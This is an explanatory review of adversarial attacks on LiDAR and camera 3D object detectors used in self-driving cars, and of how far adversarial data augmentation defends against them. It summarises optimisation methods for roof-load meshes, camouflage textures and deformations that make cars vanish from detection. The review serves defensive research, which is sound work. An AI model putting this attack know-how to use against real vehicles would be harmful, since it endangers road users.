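# Adversarial data augmentation as a defence for 3D object detectors, and how far it protects against physical attacks

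## 3D detectors, adversarial objects and adversarial training

A 3D object detector is a neural network that turns a vehicle's sensor data into a list of boxes, one for each car, pedestrian or cyclist it finds. Each box has a position, size, heading, class and confidence score. A self-driving car uses this list to plan its route and set its speed, so an error in the list can cause a driving error.

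Since 2013 researchers have known that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a neural network give a wrong answer. An adversarial object is the physical equivalent, with a shape or surface pattern optimised to make a detector fail when the object is present. Oddly shaped roof cargo or a pattern painted over the whole body can hide a car from a detector. One defence is to render such objects by computer, add them to the training data with the correct bounding boxes, and train the detector to find the vehicles anyway. It is hard to establish whether this protects against an object somebody actually builds, and the answer depends on how the detectors work and what an experiment measures.

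### What the detectors take in and put out

A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them. Its output is a point cloud, a set of points with coordinates $x, y, z$ and usually a reflectance value. From this cloud, a detector has to predict a box for every object in the scene. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, describe each box by eight numbers: three for the centre, three for the width, length and height, one for the heading angle and one for the class. Some LiDAR detectors process the raw points, while others first sort them into the cells of a regular grid, called voxels.

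*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) uses vertical columns as its cells, each standing on a square of ground 16 cm wide. The network condenses the points in each column into 64 learned features and arranges the results as a "pseudo-image" of the scene from above. An ordinary image network then processes the pseudo-image and predicts the boxes. In a typical scan, about 97 per cent of the columns contain no points, so most of the pseudo-image is blank.

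Cameras record colour and texture but no distances, so a camera detector has to infer depth. Li, Lian and Chen (2023), in *Adv3D*, distinguish front-view detectors, which extend a network for flat image boxes with extra outputs for the 3D quantities, from bird's-eye-view (BEV) detectors, which convert image features into a map of the scene from above and predict boxes on that map. (PointPillars also works on such a map, so the term BEV detector fits it too.)

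*BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a widely cited way of making the conversion. Its network keeps a grid of cells around the car. For each cell, it places a column of reference points at preset heights, uses each camera's known projection matrix to find where those points fall in the images, and collects image features from around those spots. It also uses the map from the previous moment, corrected for the car's own motion, which helps it estimate velocity and detect partly hidden objects. A detection head then predicts boxes and velocities from the finished map.

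Paint can alter the reflectance that a LiDAR records but not the positions of the points, so attacks on LiDAR detectors work mainly by changing an object's shape. Changing its texture is usually enough to attack a camera-based detector.

### Why researchers concentrate on the missed car

A detector can report a car that does not exist, put the box in the wrong place, or miss a car that is there. Most attacks try to make it miss the object. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) suppressed detections and left the position and size of the boxes alone because "missing detections are the most problematic". Li (2025), in *OBJVanish*, also names the undetected object as the severe safety risk. A missing box is worse than one half a metre off because it gives the planning software nothing to brake for.

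Making an object disappear is also a convenient target for optimisation. A detector proposes many boxes, and the system discards those with confidence below a chosen threshold, so the attacker only has to lower the confidence. In one attacked scene from Adv3D, the confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.6, and the system discarded the box.

### How the scores work

An evaluator counts a car as detected when a predicted box matches the real one closely enough. The traditional measure of this match is intersection over union (IoU), the volume or ground area the two boxes share divided by the total they cover together. *CenterNet3D* (2020) gives the usual minimum IoU for KITTI, a benchmark recorded in Karlsruhe, as 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians.

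Suppose a car measures 4 m by 2 m from above, and the predicted box has the right size and heading but sits 0.8 m too far forward. The true and predicted boxes overlap by 3.2 × 2 = 6.4 m² and together cover 8 + 8 − 6.4 = 9.6 m². The IoU is 0.67, so under the KITTI rule the detector has missed the car.

Suppose a set of scenes contains 100 cars and the detector, at some confidence threshold, outputs 95 boxes, 90 of which match a car. Its precision is 90/95, or about 0.95, and its recall is 90/100, or 0.90. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect score, and mAP is the mean of AP over the classes.

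The *nuScenes* dataset (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the usual benchmark for BEV camera detectors, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, a LiDAR and five radars. Its evaluation matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by IoU, and averages AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The misplaced box from the example fails at the first limit and passes at the other three. One reason for the change was that a pedestrian's box is so small that a slight shift brings the IoU to zero. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) adds as a second reason that sparse LiDAR often cannot support an exact estimate of an object's extent.

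The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading, velocity and attribute (for example, whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing). The evaluation computes these five errors only on matched boxes.

$$\mathrm{NDS}=\frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\mathrm{mAP}+\sum_{e}\big(1-\min(1,e)\big)\Big]$$

Here $e$ runs over the five errors, each averaged over the classes. Caesar and colleagues compared PointPillars with a camera detector called MonoDIS. The two had almost the same mAP, 0.305 and 0.304, but PointPillars had an NDS of 0.453 and MonoDIS 0.384, mostly because MonoDIS estimated position and velocity less accurately.

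An attack that hides cars can look much milder in NDS than in mAP, because NDS also includes the errors on the boxes that are still detected. The benefit of a defence can look smaller for the same reason. If an attack halved the mAP of PointPillars and left the errors on the remaining boxes unchanged, NDS would fall from 0.453 to about 0.376, or roughly a sixth.

Attack success rate is the share of the vehicles detected without the attack that the detector misses with it. If the detector finds 90 of the 100 cars in clean scenes, and only 27 of those 90 once the adversarial object is present, the rate is 63/90, or 70 per cent. The meaning of this figure depends on the matching threshold and the baseline. Tu and colleagues count a car as detected only if the IoU exceeds 0.7, so an object that merely pushes the box 0.8 m forward counts as a success, although the planning software would still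 receive a box. They therefore also plot recall over a range of thresholds. As for the baseline, if a plain crate of the same size makes the detector lose 9 of the 90 cars, then 10 of the 70 percentage points are not due to the optimisation.

### From pixel noise to objects

The classic attack on a vision network alters pixels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studies a form in which the attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount and uses the network's gradients to find the change that most increases its error. The resulting noise is tailored to one image. Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to LiDAR by shifting individual points, by up to 10 cm in one of their illustrations.

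Both versions assume that an attacker can edit the sensor data. Tu and colleagues object that a real scanner may be unable to produce the altered point cloud, because its lasers fire at fixed angles. Zhang and colleagues defend the attack as plausible because scanners make range errors. Scanners do make such errors, but the attack gets its strength from changes that line up with a particular network's gradients, and ordinary range errors do not.

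An object has to work under other conditions. Its maker settles the shape and the paint once, and afterwards distance, angle, light and background change from frame to frame. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, started from the observation that ordinary adversarial images tend to lose their effect after a modest change of viewpoint. Their remedy, expectation over transformation, is to optimise the average result over many viewpoints:

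$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y'\mid t(x'))-\lambda\, d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the original texture and $x'$ the altered one. The variable $t$ is a random combination of pose, distance, lighting and noise, drawn from a distribution $T$, and $t(x')$ is the rendered picture of the object under those conditions. $P(y'\mid\cdot)$ is the network's probability for $y'$, the wrong class that the attacker wants. The term $d$ measures the visible colour difference from the unaltered object, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of combinations, renders the object under each, traces the gradients back through the renderer to the texture, and adjusts the texture by their average.

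Athalye and colleagues made 200 such textures for ten 3D models and rendered each in 100 new random poses. On average, the network chose the attacker's class in 83.4 per cent of the renderings. They then added camera noise and the printer's colour errors to $T$ and had two objects printed in colour. The network classified a turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100. The experiment proved that such objects can exist, but it tested only an image classifier to which the attackers had full access. A wider range of conditions in $T$ also generally requires a larger change to the texture.

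The same principle applies to detectors, but with a different target. Adv3D optimises a texture to lower the confidence of every box in view, averaged over positions on the ground in front of the camera and over the training scenes. A texture that remains effective across these positions and scenes works without advance knowledge of the scene.

### Adversarial training as a formula

Mądry and colleagues write the defence as a contest between two optimisations. For pixel noise it reads

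$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network, $(x,y)$ for an input and its correct answer drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $\delta$ for the noise, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of noises the attacker may use, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows with the network's error. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. With objects in place of noise, the formula becomes

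$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\,p\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[L\big(\theta,R(x,a,p),y\big)\big]$$

Here $a$ is an object, meaning a particular texture or shape, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of allowed objects, such as all shapes that fit within certain dimensions. The pair $(x,y)$ is now a driving scene with its true boxes, $p$ is a pose drawn from a range $\mathcal{P}$, and $R$ is the renderer that inserts the object into the sensor data.

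With pixel noise, the attacker picks new noise for every image, whereas here one object must work across all scenes and poses. The maximum is therefore taken over the average loss, instead of separately for each scene before averaging. Training against a new object in each scene would be stricter, because the average of the worst-case losses is never smaller than the worst average loss. However, a single object is closer to what an attacker could bolt to a roof.

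If training brings the value of this formula close to zero, no object in $\mathcal{A}$ does much harm on average. This guarantee covers only objects in $\mathcal{A}$ as the renderer produces them, and it assumes that the inner search finds the worst object. Mądry and colleagues tested the last assumption for pixel noise by restarting the search from 100,000 random points on individual images. The searches reached similar losses, which suggests that much worse noise would be hard to find. However, they used handwritten digits and small photographs, and searching over meshes or textures through a renderer is a different problem, so the result may not hold there. Adversarial training can also reduce ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that it made LiDAR detectors harder to fool but less accurate on clean scans.

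### Replacing the search with a collection

The inner search takes most of the computation. Suppose it runs for 100 steps and averages over 40 poses at each step, the batch size that Athalye and colleagues used. A single update of the detector's weights then requires 4,000 renderings, each with a forward and a backward pass through the detector, and ten thousand updates require 40 million renderings. Athalye and colleagues were only attacking one finished classifier, not training one, yet they still reused up to 80 per cent of the poses from one step to the next because new ones took so much computation.

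Adversarial augmentation leaves the search out. The experimenter assembles a collection $Q$ of objects and draws from it during training:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\,p\sim\mathcal{P},\,a\sim Q}\big[L\big(\theta,R(x,a,p),y\big)\big]$$

The collection may hold a single object optimised against the detector before adversarial training, as in Adv3D, where the min-max loop required too much computation, or it may consist of random, unoptimised shapes. In either case, training minimises the average loss over the collection instead of the maximum loss over all possible objects, and the objects stay fixed as the detector's weights change. In principle the difference is large, because a detector that handles 99 objects out of 100 perfectly and fails completely on the last has a low average loss, but an attacker who finds that last object will build it. One compromise, which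 Tu and colleagues use for their rooftop shapes, is to take one step of the search for every update of the detector.

Papers often use the term "adversarial training" for all of these methods, including fine-tuning on a fixed set of pictures of one object. This can mislead readers, because the guarantee depends on training against the worst-case attack within the allowed limits, and fine-tuning on fixed pictures involves no search for that attack.

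### Five tests of a hardened detector

The mildest test presents the adversarial object from the training data in new scenes or poses. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) gives an example using camouflage, an adversarial texture that covers a whole vehicle. The camouflage cut the detection score of the larger BEVFormer model from 0.618 to 0.191, and fine-tuning on 500 samples made with the same camouflage brought it back to 0.615. However, the detector may have learned little more than that this one pattern belongs to a car.

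To check whether training protects against more than the object it used, the experimenter can run the same procedure again to make a new object with a different texture or shape, then test the detector on it. When Li, Lian and Chen did this in Adv3D, their hardened detector did better against the training object but practically no better against the new one. In terms of the formula, training had reduced the loss at one point of $\mathcal{A}$ but barely changed the maximum. Training on a broad collection of objects should improve the result on a new one, but would still show protection against only one method of making them, since the new object shares the renderer, the size limits and usually the starting shape of the old ones.

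Objects made by a different method, or for a different detector, do not have that tie. They may lie outside $\mathcal{A}$, as a strange shape does when training varied only the paint. Results with them are hard to interpret, though, because transfer between detectors is unreliable. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) names transfer as one of the two main bottlenecks of 3D camouflage, along with physical robustness. A hardened detector may withstand a borrowed object only because the object was always weak against it, so the same object must also be tested on the unhardened version. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), which studies detectors that find people in 2D images, shows how misleading a few such trials can be. Textures optimised against one undefended and two defended detectors each failed against at least one defence, but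 a single set of clothes later broke several of the defences.

In an adaptive attack, the adversary optimises the object against the hardened detector itself. The worst object for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones, so resistance to earlier objects is weak evidence of resistance to newly optimised ones. Mądry and colleagues measured this gap for pixel noise. Their hardened network for small photographs correctly classified more than 64 per cent of the images under attacks made for other networks, but 46 per cent under the strongest attack on the network itself. Zhang and colleagues found that simple defences for LiDAR, such as flipping the point cloud, helped little once the attacker knew about them. A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness if the search was badly tuned, because such a search fails against weak detectors too.

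Testing a built object replaces the renderer $R$ with a printer, daylight and a real sensor. Printed colours drift and surfaces shine, so an object can be less effective than its rendering, and it can also differ from the rendering in ways that were not varied during training. The detector may change as well. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), which studies adversarial posters for the road surface, explains that camera detectors depend on their camera's parameters, so a physical test first requires training a detector for the camera and the site. The physical test therefore uses a different network from the one with the published benchmark score.

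Whether to build the object physically is also independent of the other choices, because an experimenter can print an object used in training, an unseen one, or an adaptive one optimised against the hardened detector. If a printed copy of the training object fails to hide a car, we still don't know whether a printed adaptive object would hide it.

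## Objects on car roofs: random and adversarial shapes for LiDAR detectors

Cars sometimes carry furniture, bicycles or canoes on the roof, but such loads are rare in driving datasets. Tu and colleagues exploited this gap by optimising the shape of a roof load until the detector missed the car underneath. They then trained the detector on cars with simulated roof loads and optimised a new shape against the retrained detector.

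### How a roof load hides a car

The load is a closed mesh of 320 triangles and 162 vertices. It starts as a slightly flattened sphere, and the optimiser can move the vertices within a box 1.4 m long, 1.4 m wide and 1 m high.

A point cloud shows only the parts of a car that the laser hit, so to place the mesh, Tu and colleagues fit a 3D car model to the points and treat the top 20 cm of the model as the roof. They then use ray casting to simulate rays at the angles of the real scanner, a 64-beam Velodyne, compute where the rays hit the mesh, and add those points to the scan.

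The detector processes the altered scan, and the optimiser adjusts the mesh to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{(b,s)}-\mathrm{IoU}(b^{*},b)\,\log(1-s)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^{2}$$

The first sum runs over every box $b$ that the detector proposes with a confidence $s$ above 0.1 and an IoU above 0.1 with the car's true box $b^{*}$. A box with an IoU of 0.8 adds 1.84 to the sum if its confidence is 0.9 and 0.18 if its confidence is 0.2. The sum must include the weaker boxes because a detector that loses its best box for a car can still use the next one. In the second sum, $\delta_i$ is the offset of vertex $i$ from the average position of its neighbours. This term has a small weight $\lambda$ and keeps the surface smooth. The search averages the loss over many cars and scenes.

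For the defence experiment, Tu and colleagues used PIXOR, a detector that sorts points into voxels, records only whether each one contains a point, and predicts boxes as seen from above. Gradients can't pass from the detector's output through this yes-or-no record to the mesh's vertices, so the attack uses a genetic algorithm. It keeps 16 candidate meshes, averages each one's score over 100 trials, retains the best, and replaces the others with mixtures of successful candidates, some randomly altered. The resulting mesh had a success rate of 77.3 per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

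### Two ways to train with roof loads

The simpler defence generates a new random shape for every training scene, without any search. The program scatters 50 to 200 points around a centre, connects them into a solid block of tetrahedra, and removes up to 300 tetrahedra from the outside, keeping the block in one piece. The remaining outer faces form a watertight mesh (a surface without holes). The program then picks a random car among those with at least 10 LiDAR points, puts the mesh on its roof and renders it as in the attack. The detector trains on the altered scan, with the car's true box as the correct answer.

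Adversarial training, the second defence, starts with a mesh from the same random generator. The program alternates one search step with one detector update. Every 30 steps, it replaces the mesh with a new random one, which prevents the detector from specialising in one slowly changing shape.

The adversary used in this training is weaker than the one in the final test. Each generation of the genetic algorithm takes 16 × 100 = 1,600 runs of the detector, and the algorithm reduces its random changes only after 100 generations without progress, so a full attack can last hundreds of generations. A training mesh gets at most 30 steps, and the detector keeps changing during them. The shapes in this defence probably fall between random and fully adversarial, so the two defences are more alike than their names suggest.

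### What the hardened detector gained

When the mesh was optimised anew against each hardened detector, training with random shapes lowered the attack's success rate from 77.3 to 14.4 per cent, and adversarial training lowered it to 10.8 per cent. These are relative reductions of about 81 and 86 per cent.

Tu and colleagues also attacked with six ordinary objects. They took existing 3D models and ran a search that could move each vertex by up to 3 cm, rotate the object, and shift it by up to 10 cm. An altered couch still looks like a couch, and a separate classifier recognised the altered objects in at least 92 per cent of cases. The table shows the percentage of cars hidden.

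| Object | Unaltered object, original PIXOR | Optimised, original PIXOR | Optimised, after random shapes | Optimised, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free shape | – | 77.3 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Couch | 23.3 | 68.6 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| Canoe | 26.9 | 59.5 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Table | 18.9 | 48.0 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| Cabinet | 20.7 | 54.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Chair | 14.1 | 23.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Bike | 19.6 | 32.4 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

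The free-shape attack was certainly adaptive. It is less clear whether the attacks with ordinary objects were, because Tu and colleagues write only that they "launch attacks with common objects" on the defended model. If they reused the meshes made for the original PIXOR, those rows report results from a milder test.

The canoe remained the most dangerous object, hiding almost one car in five under either defence. Tu and colleagues do not explain this, but its length may be the reason. The canoe is 3.5 m long, while the generator draws its points from a normal distribution with a spread of 0.5, presumably in metres, so very few random shapes reach that far. The bicycle, with its thin frame, is also unlike a chipped block, and random shapes removed only 57 per cent of the successful attacks with it. If this explanation is right, adding long and thin shapes to the generator would be an easy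 improvement, and a useful one because people do carry canoes and bicycles on car roofs.

Neither defence changed accuracy much on unaltered scenes. On the KITTI validation set, AP was 74.37 for the original PIXOR, 74.92 after training with random shapes and 73.97 after adversarial training. The 0.4-point loss after adversarial training is small, and Tu and colleagues report only one figure for each model.

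Chance could also affect the comparison between the two defences. In another part of the study, Tu and colleagues trained two undefended PIXOR models that differed only in their random seed and optimised a mesh against each. The success rates were 77.3 and 72.1 per cent, a gap of 5.2 points, which is larger than the 3.6-point gap between the two defences on the free shape. Adversarial training had the lower rate in all seven rows of the table, but each column comes from one trained detector, so the rows are not independent confirmations. The fall from 77 per cent to below 15 is far too large for a change of seed to explain.

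### Why random shapes do nearly as well

Training PIXOR on random shapes removed most of the attack's successes, even though those shapes carry no information about its particular weaknesses. This suggests that much of the original weakness was a gap in the training data, which was Tu and colleagues' reason for proposing the defence. The results for unaltered objects support this explanation. Before this training, a couch, canoe or bicycle that nobody had optimised hid between 14 and 27 per cent of the cars. Afterwards, the optimised version of each object hid fewer cars than the unaltered version had hidden before.

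Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on five detectors, not including PIXOR, in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*. They define success as the relative fall in AP, so their percentages are not comparable with those in the table. On KITTI, a plain sphere on the roof lowered the 3D AP of PointPillars by 26 per cent, and an optimised mesh lowered it by 44 per cent. They then moved the objects to scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, without re-optimising them. In these scenes, the plain sphere did about as much damage as the optimised meshes to three of the detectors. For example, the sphere lowered SECOND's bird's-eye-view AP by 43.9 per cent, while two optimised meshes lowered it by 43.0 and 42.9 per cent.

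Some of the drop in 3D scores may come from boxes with the wrong height. On KITTI, the sphere reduced PointPillars' 3D AP by 26 per cent but reduced its AP measured from above, which ignores height, by only 7 per cent. A load on the roof could easily make the predicted box too tall. Tu and colleagues score boxes only from above, so height errors do not inflate their success rates.

Missing data cannot be the whole explanation, because optimisation raised the couch's success rate from 23 to 69 per cent, and the sphere from which the free shape started had little effect on a variant of PIXOR. But the gap in the data also helps the optimiser. Ordinary training hardly constrains the detector's output for cars with something above the roof, so the optimiser can find shapes that make the output badly wrong. Adding correctly labelled examples of random roof loads to the training data leaves fewer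 such shapes to find.

The scanner's coarse resolution may also help the defence. The Velodyne's beams lie about 0.4 degrees apart, or 14 cm at a distance of 20 m, so a load one metre high returns about seven rows of points at 20 m and three or four at 40 m. Two meshes that look quite different to a person can therefore produce nearly the same scan. In the earlier formula, the renderer $R$ maps the enormous set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible meshes to a much smaller variety of inputs, which a random collection can cover fairly well. Cameras record much finer detail, so random textures might not cover the possible images as easily. The contrast with Adv3D, where hardening barely helped against a new object, also has a simpler cause. That detector was trained on a single texture, whereas PIXOR was trained on a new shape in every scene.

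Tu and colleagues do not report how often the unaltered objects hide cars from the hardened detector. Those figures would help to show whether its remaining failures come from gaps in the training data or from the attacker's optimisation of the shapes. If an unaltered canoe still hid nearly 20 per cent of the cars, the failures would mostly be due to gaps in the data, and training on more varied shapes might remove them. If it hid almost none, the failures would come from the optimisation, and the defence would need a stronger adversary during training.

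### How far the result reaches

Tu and colleagues call their defence experiment a pilot study and acknowledge that attacks still succeed in 5 to 20 per cent of cases. They suggest that full adversarial training might prevent these remaining attacks, given enough computing power.

Tu and colleagues hardened only PIXOR, which was one of the easiest detectors they attacked. The same kind of attack hid 57.5 per cent of the cars from PointPillars and 32.3 per cent from PointRCNN, a detector that works on the raw points. PointRCNN proposes a box for every point, so a nearby car with many points produces too many boxes for the attack to suppress, and the attack almost never succeeded near the scanner. When they replaced PIXOR's voxels with columns like those of PointPillars and kept the rest of the network, the attack became much weaker without any special training. A detector of this kind has less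 to gain from hardening, and it is not known whether random shapes would again remove four fifths of the failures.

The low success rates also depend on the quality of the final search. Cheng and colleagues changed the optimiser and the loss, which on PointPillars nearly doubled the relative fall in bird's-eye-view AP, from 12 to 23 per cent. On PV-RCNN, which combines voxels with raw points, the original method produced a mesh that lowered AP by 2 per cent, less than the 7 per cent for a plain sphere. Optimiser settings that work on one detector can evidently fail on another. On a variant of PIXOR that provides gradients, the genetic algorithm performed about as well as a gradient-based search, which is somewhat reassuring, but that detector was undefended. The success rates of 14.4 and 10.8 per cent come from one search method, and a better method could find more damaging shapes.

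All the roof loads in these tests were simulated. The program adds the load's points to the scan and keeps all the original ones, including points behind the load that a real object would block. The detectors also ignore reflectance, although real materials differ in how much laser light they return. Tu and colleagues say that an attacker could 3D-print the mesh, but they did not build one. Cheng and colleagues printed an object, placed it on a small car and reported that the attack carried over to a real LiDAR. They did not test a defence, either in simulation or physically.

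The training also varied only the objects on the roof, so it gives no evidence about cars with deformed bodywork. It does not cover the texture of those objects either, which matters when a detector uses a camera as well as LiDAR, as in the systems that Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked.

### Newer attacks on undefended detectors

In *OBJVanish*, Li uses things that people ordinarily carry instead of a specially made shape, and targets a pedestrian instead of a car. The method optimises a short description with a verb, an object and a position, such as "pushing a wheelchair in front of the body". A text-to-3D model turns the description into a figure, a renderer inserts it into a LiDAR scene, and the detector's confidence guides the next choice of words. In the physical test, participants reproduced ten of the resulting poses with real objects while walking towards a car with a 128-beam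 LiDAR.

Between 82 and 91 per cent of these attacks succeeded, depending on the detector. Li's criterion for success is stricter than that of Tu and colleagues, because the detector must output either no box or only one with an IoU below 0.1. The study includes no hardened detector. Li did fine-tune the six detectors on about 5,000 frames from real scans, but describes this as preparation for the physical test, not as a defence.

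One of Li's results bears on the question of missing data. When Li chose the descriptions at random, the figures evaded the six detectors in 71 per cent of cases on average, compared with 87.7 per cent for the optimised descriptions. As with the sphere in CARLA, much of the effect did not depend on optimisation. Adding people with random objects to the training data would be the obvious counterpart to adding random roof loads, and Li's method would allow it.

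Li's version of the roof attack by Tu and colleagues had a success rate of 79.3 per cent against PointRCNN in simulated scenes. Tu and colleagues had reported 32.3 per cent against the same detector on KITTI cars.

In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection* (AAAI 2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues attack detectors with water mist and smoke. They sprayed mist and released smoke around a parked car, recorded both with a 32-beam LiDAR, and trained a generative network to produce similar point clouds. They attached these artificial clouds to cars in KITTI and nuScenes, keeping only the nearest point along each laser beam so that the mist blocks whatever lies behind it. Dense mist hid 83 to 95 per cent of the cars from twelve detectors. The effect depends heavily on density, and in the paper's extended version (2024) the thinnest mist hid only 13 per cent of the cars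 from PV-RCNN.

Zheng and colleagues also trained PV-RCNN on a mixture of clean and misty scans and concluded that this makes the detector more robust. But they tested it only on clean scans, so their results don't show how well it performs in mist. On the clean scans, AP went from 90.02 to 89.99 for cars of moderate difficulty and from 98.72 to 98.98 for easy ones, so the extra data did no harm in good weather.

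Training might also help less here than it did with roof loads. A roof load adds points and leaves most of the car's points in place, so a detector can learn to disregard the additions. In Zheng and colleagues' recordings, by contrast, mist removed 57 to 64 per cent of the points on the front of the car. Carried objects can also hide the person behind them. When Li placed blocks over parts of simulated pedestrians, covering the torso caused a miss in 80 per cent of cases and covering the head in 52 per cent. A detector trained on such scenes would still have to find the car or person from the remaining points.

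## Deformed vehicles and moved points in LiDAR training

In *3D-VField* (2022), Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues change the shape of the car itself rather than adding loads to its roof. They learn deformations that make PointPillars fail, apply them to cars in the training scans, and train a new detector on the result. They aim to improve detection of damaged cars, old cars, sports cars and foreign models, which are rare in KITTI. Zhang and colleagues instead train on scans in which an algorithm has moved, deleted or added individual points.

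### How the deformations work

Lehner and colleagues fill a box the size of a typical car, 4.6 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.6 m high, with a grid of 1,656 vectors spaced 20 cm apart. To deform a car, they scale this vector field to the car's box and shift each LiDAR point according to the nearest vectors.

The search for a field resembles the search for a roof load. The optimiser starts with random vectors of about 1 cm and adjusts them to lower the confidence of every PointPillars box that overlaps the deformed car. It minimises the loss of Tu and colleagues, without the smoothness term, over the cars in all 3,712 training scans. The detector's weights stay fixed, and no component of a vector may exceed 30 cm.

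Points may move only along the line from the scanner, because the direction of each laser pulse is fixed. If a door is dented, the pulse travels slightly further along that line before it hits metal. The program therefore projects each vector onto the line and discards the sideways part, which would put the point where no pulse had gone. The rule also keeps the number of points constant, which is less realistic for severe damage. If a crash has torn off a bumper, some real pulses would miss the car and hit whatever is behind it.

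To keep the surface smooth, the program averages the $k=2$ nearest vectors. In the extended version of the work, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2023), in *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions*, give the shift of a point as

$$m=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j/d_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} 1/d_j}$$

where $r_j$ is the projected vector and $d_j$ its distance from the point. If one vector 5 cm away pushes the point back by 20 cm and another 10 cm away pulls it forward by 10 cm, the point moves back by 10 cm. The 2022 paper prints a different formula, which multiplies by the distance and so favours the vector further away. Both papers report the same detection results, so one of the formulas presumably does not match the code that produced them.

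A vector field can deform any car because its vectors belong to positions in the bounding box, such as the left front corner, rather than to the points of one scan. Older attacks compute a separate shift for every point of every car, so the shifts cannot be reused on a new car.

If all cars share a single field, a vector that pushes a point away from the scanner when the car is on one side pulls it closer when the car is on the other. Lehner and colleagues therefore sort the cars into 12 groups by the angle at which the scanner sees them, and learn six fields for each group. On cars from the validation set, these fields had a success rate of 63.4 per cent against the original PointPillars, at a detection threshold of 0.7 3D IoU. The rate was 55.1 per cent with one group and 44.8 per cent with 360 groups, where the fields overfitted to the training cars.

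The 2023 paper also reports that at 11 of the 12 angles, the fields pull one corner of the car towards the scanner and push the opposite corner away, so that the car appears to have turned. For a box of 4.6 by 1.8 m, a heading error of about 16 degrees is enough to bring the IoU below 0.7. A scanner directly behind the car records mainly its rear, and moving the rear's two edges by 30 cm in opposite directions turns this surface by about 18 degrees. Many of the attack's successes are therefore probably cars detected with the wrong heading rather than cars missed entirely.

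### Results on unfamiliar cars

This defence is adversarial augmentation because the deformation fields stay fixed while the new detector trains. In each scan, Lehner and colleagues deform one randomly chosen object with one of the six fields for its angle. They trained PointPillars, SECOND (which uses voxels) and Part-A² (which also predicts where each point lies within its object) this way on KITTI, but learned the fields only against PointPillars.

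Lehner and colleagues then tested the detectors, without further training, on two other datasets. The Waymo Open Dataset contains real scans from the United States, where cars differ in shape and size from those in KITTI. Its scans are also about 50 per cent denser. They made the other dataset, CrashD, with a driving simulator that models collisions. It has 15,340 scenes and 46,936 cars, scanned by a simulated 64-beam LiDAR similar to KITTI's. Half of the cars are ordinary models, and the rest are old cars or sports cars. Each damaged car also appears repaired in the same place, so the difference between a detector's scores on damaged and repaired cars comes from the damage alone.

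The table gives AP for cars. The limit for a match is an IoU of 0.7 on KITTI and CrashD and 0.5 on Waymo.

| Detector | KITTI, moderate | Waymo | Ordinary, intact | Ordinary, damaged | Rare, intact | Rare, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 77.11 | 40.86 | 65.20 | 43.67 | 34.14 | 22.48 |
| with deformed cars | 77.13 | 44.61 | 67.95 | 52.87 | 43.40 | 30.37 |
| SECOND | 78.68 | 42.45 | 72.73 | 56.74 | 41.85 | 32.84 |
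| with deformed cars | 78.56 | 43.51 | 76.54 | 60.51 | 47.47 | 36.14 |
| Part-A² | 79.16 | 49.76 | 83.05 | 63.25 | 74.03 | 52.33 |
| with deformed cars | 79.26 | 56.08 | 88.80 | 73.80 | 81.10 | 61.34 |

All three detectors improved on every group of unfamiliar cars, although SECOND gained only 1.1 points on Waymo. Accuracy on KITTI hardly changed. PointPillars had the largest loss there, 1.2 points on easy cars, but gained 1.0 point on hard ones.

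These gains may come from more accurate boxes rather than fewer missed cars. On ordinary intact cars in CrashD, the original PointPillars has an AP of 98.91 at an IoU limit of 0.5, compared with 65.20 at the limit of 0.7 used in the table. It finds nearly all of these cars but often draws the box inaccurately. Lehner and colleagues suggest in the 2023 paper that training on cars that appear rotated helps the detector estimate heading, which would raise AP at 0.7 even if it missed just as many cars. Scores at 0.5 for the hardened detector on damaged cars would help separate the effect of better boxes from that of fewer missed cars.

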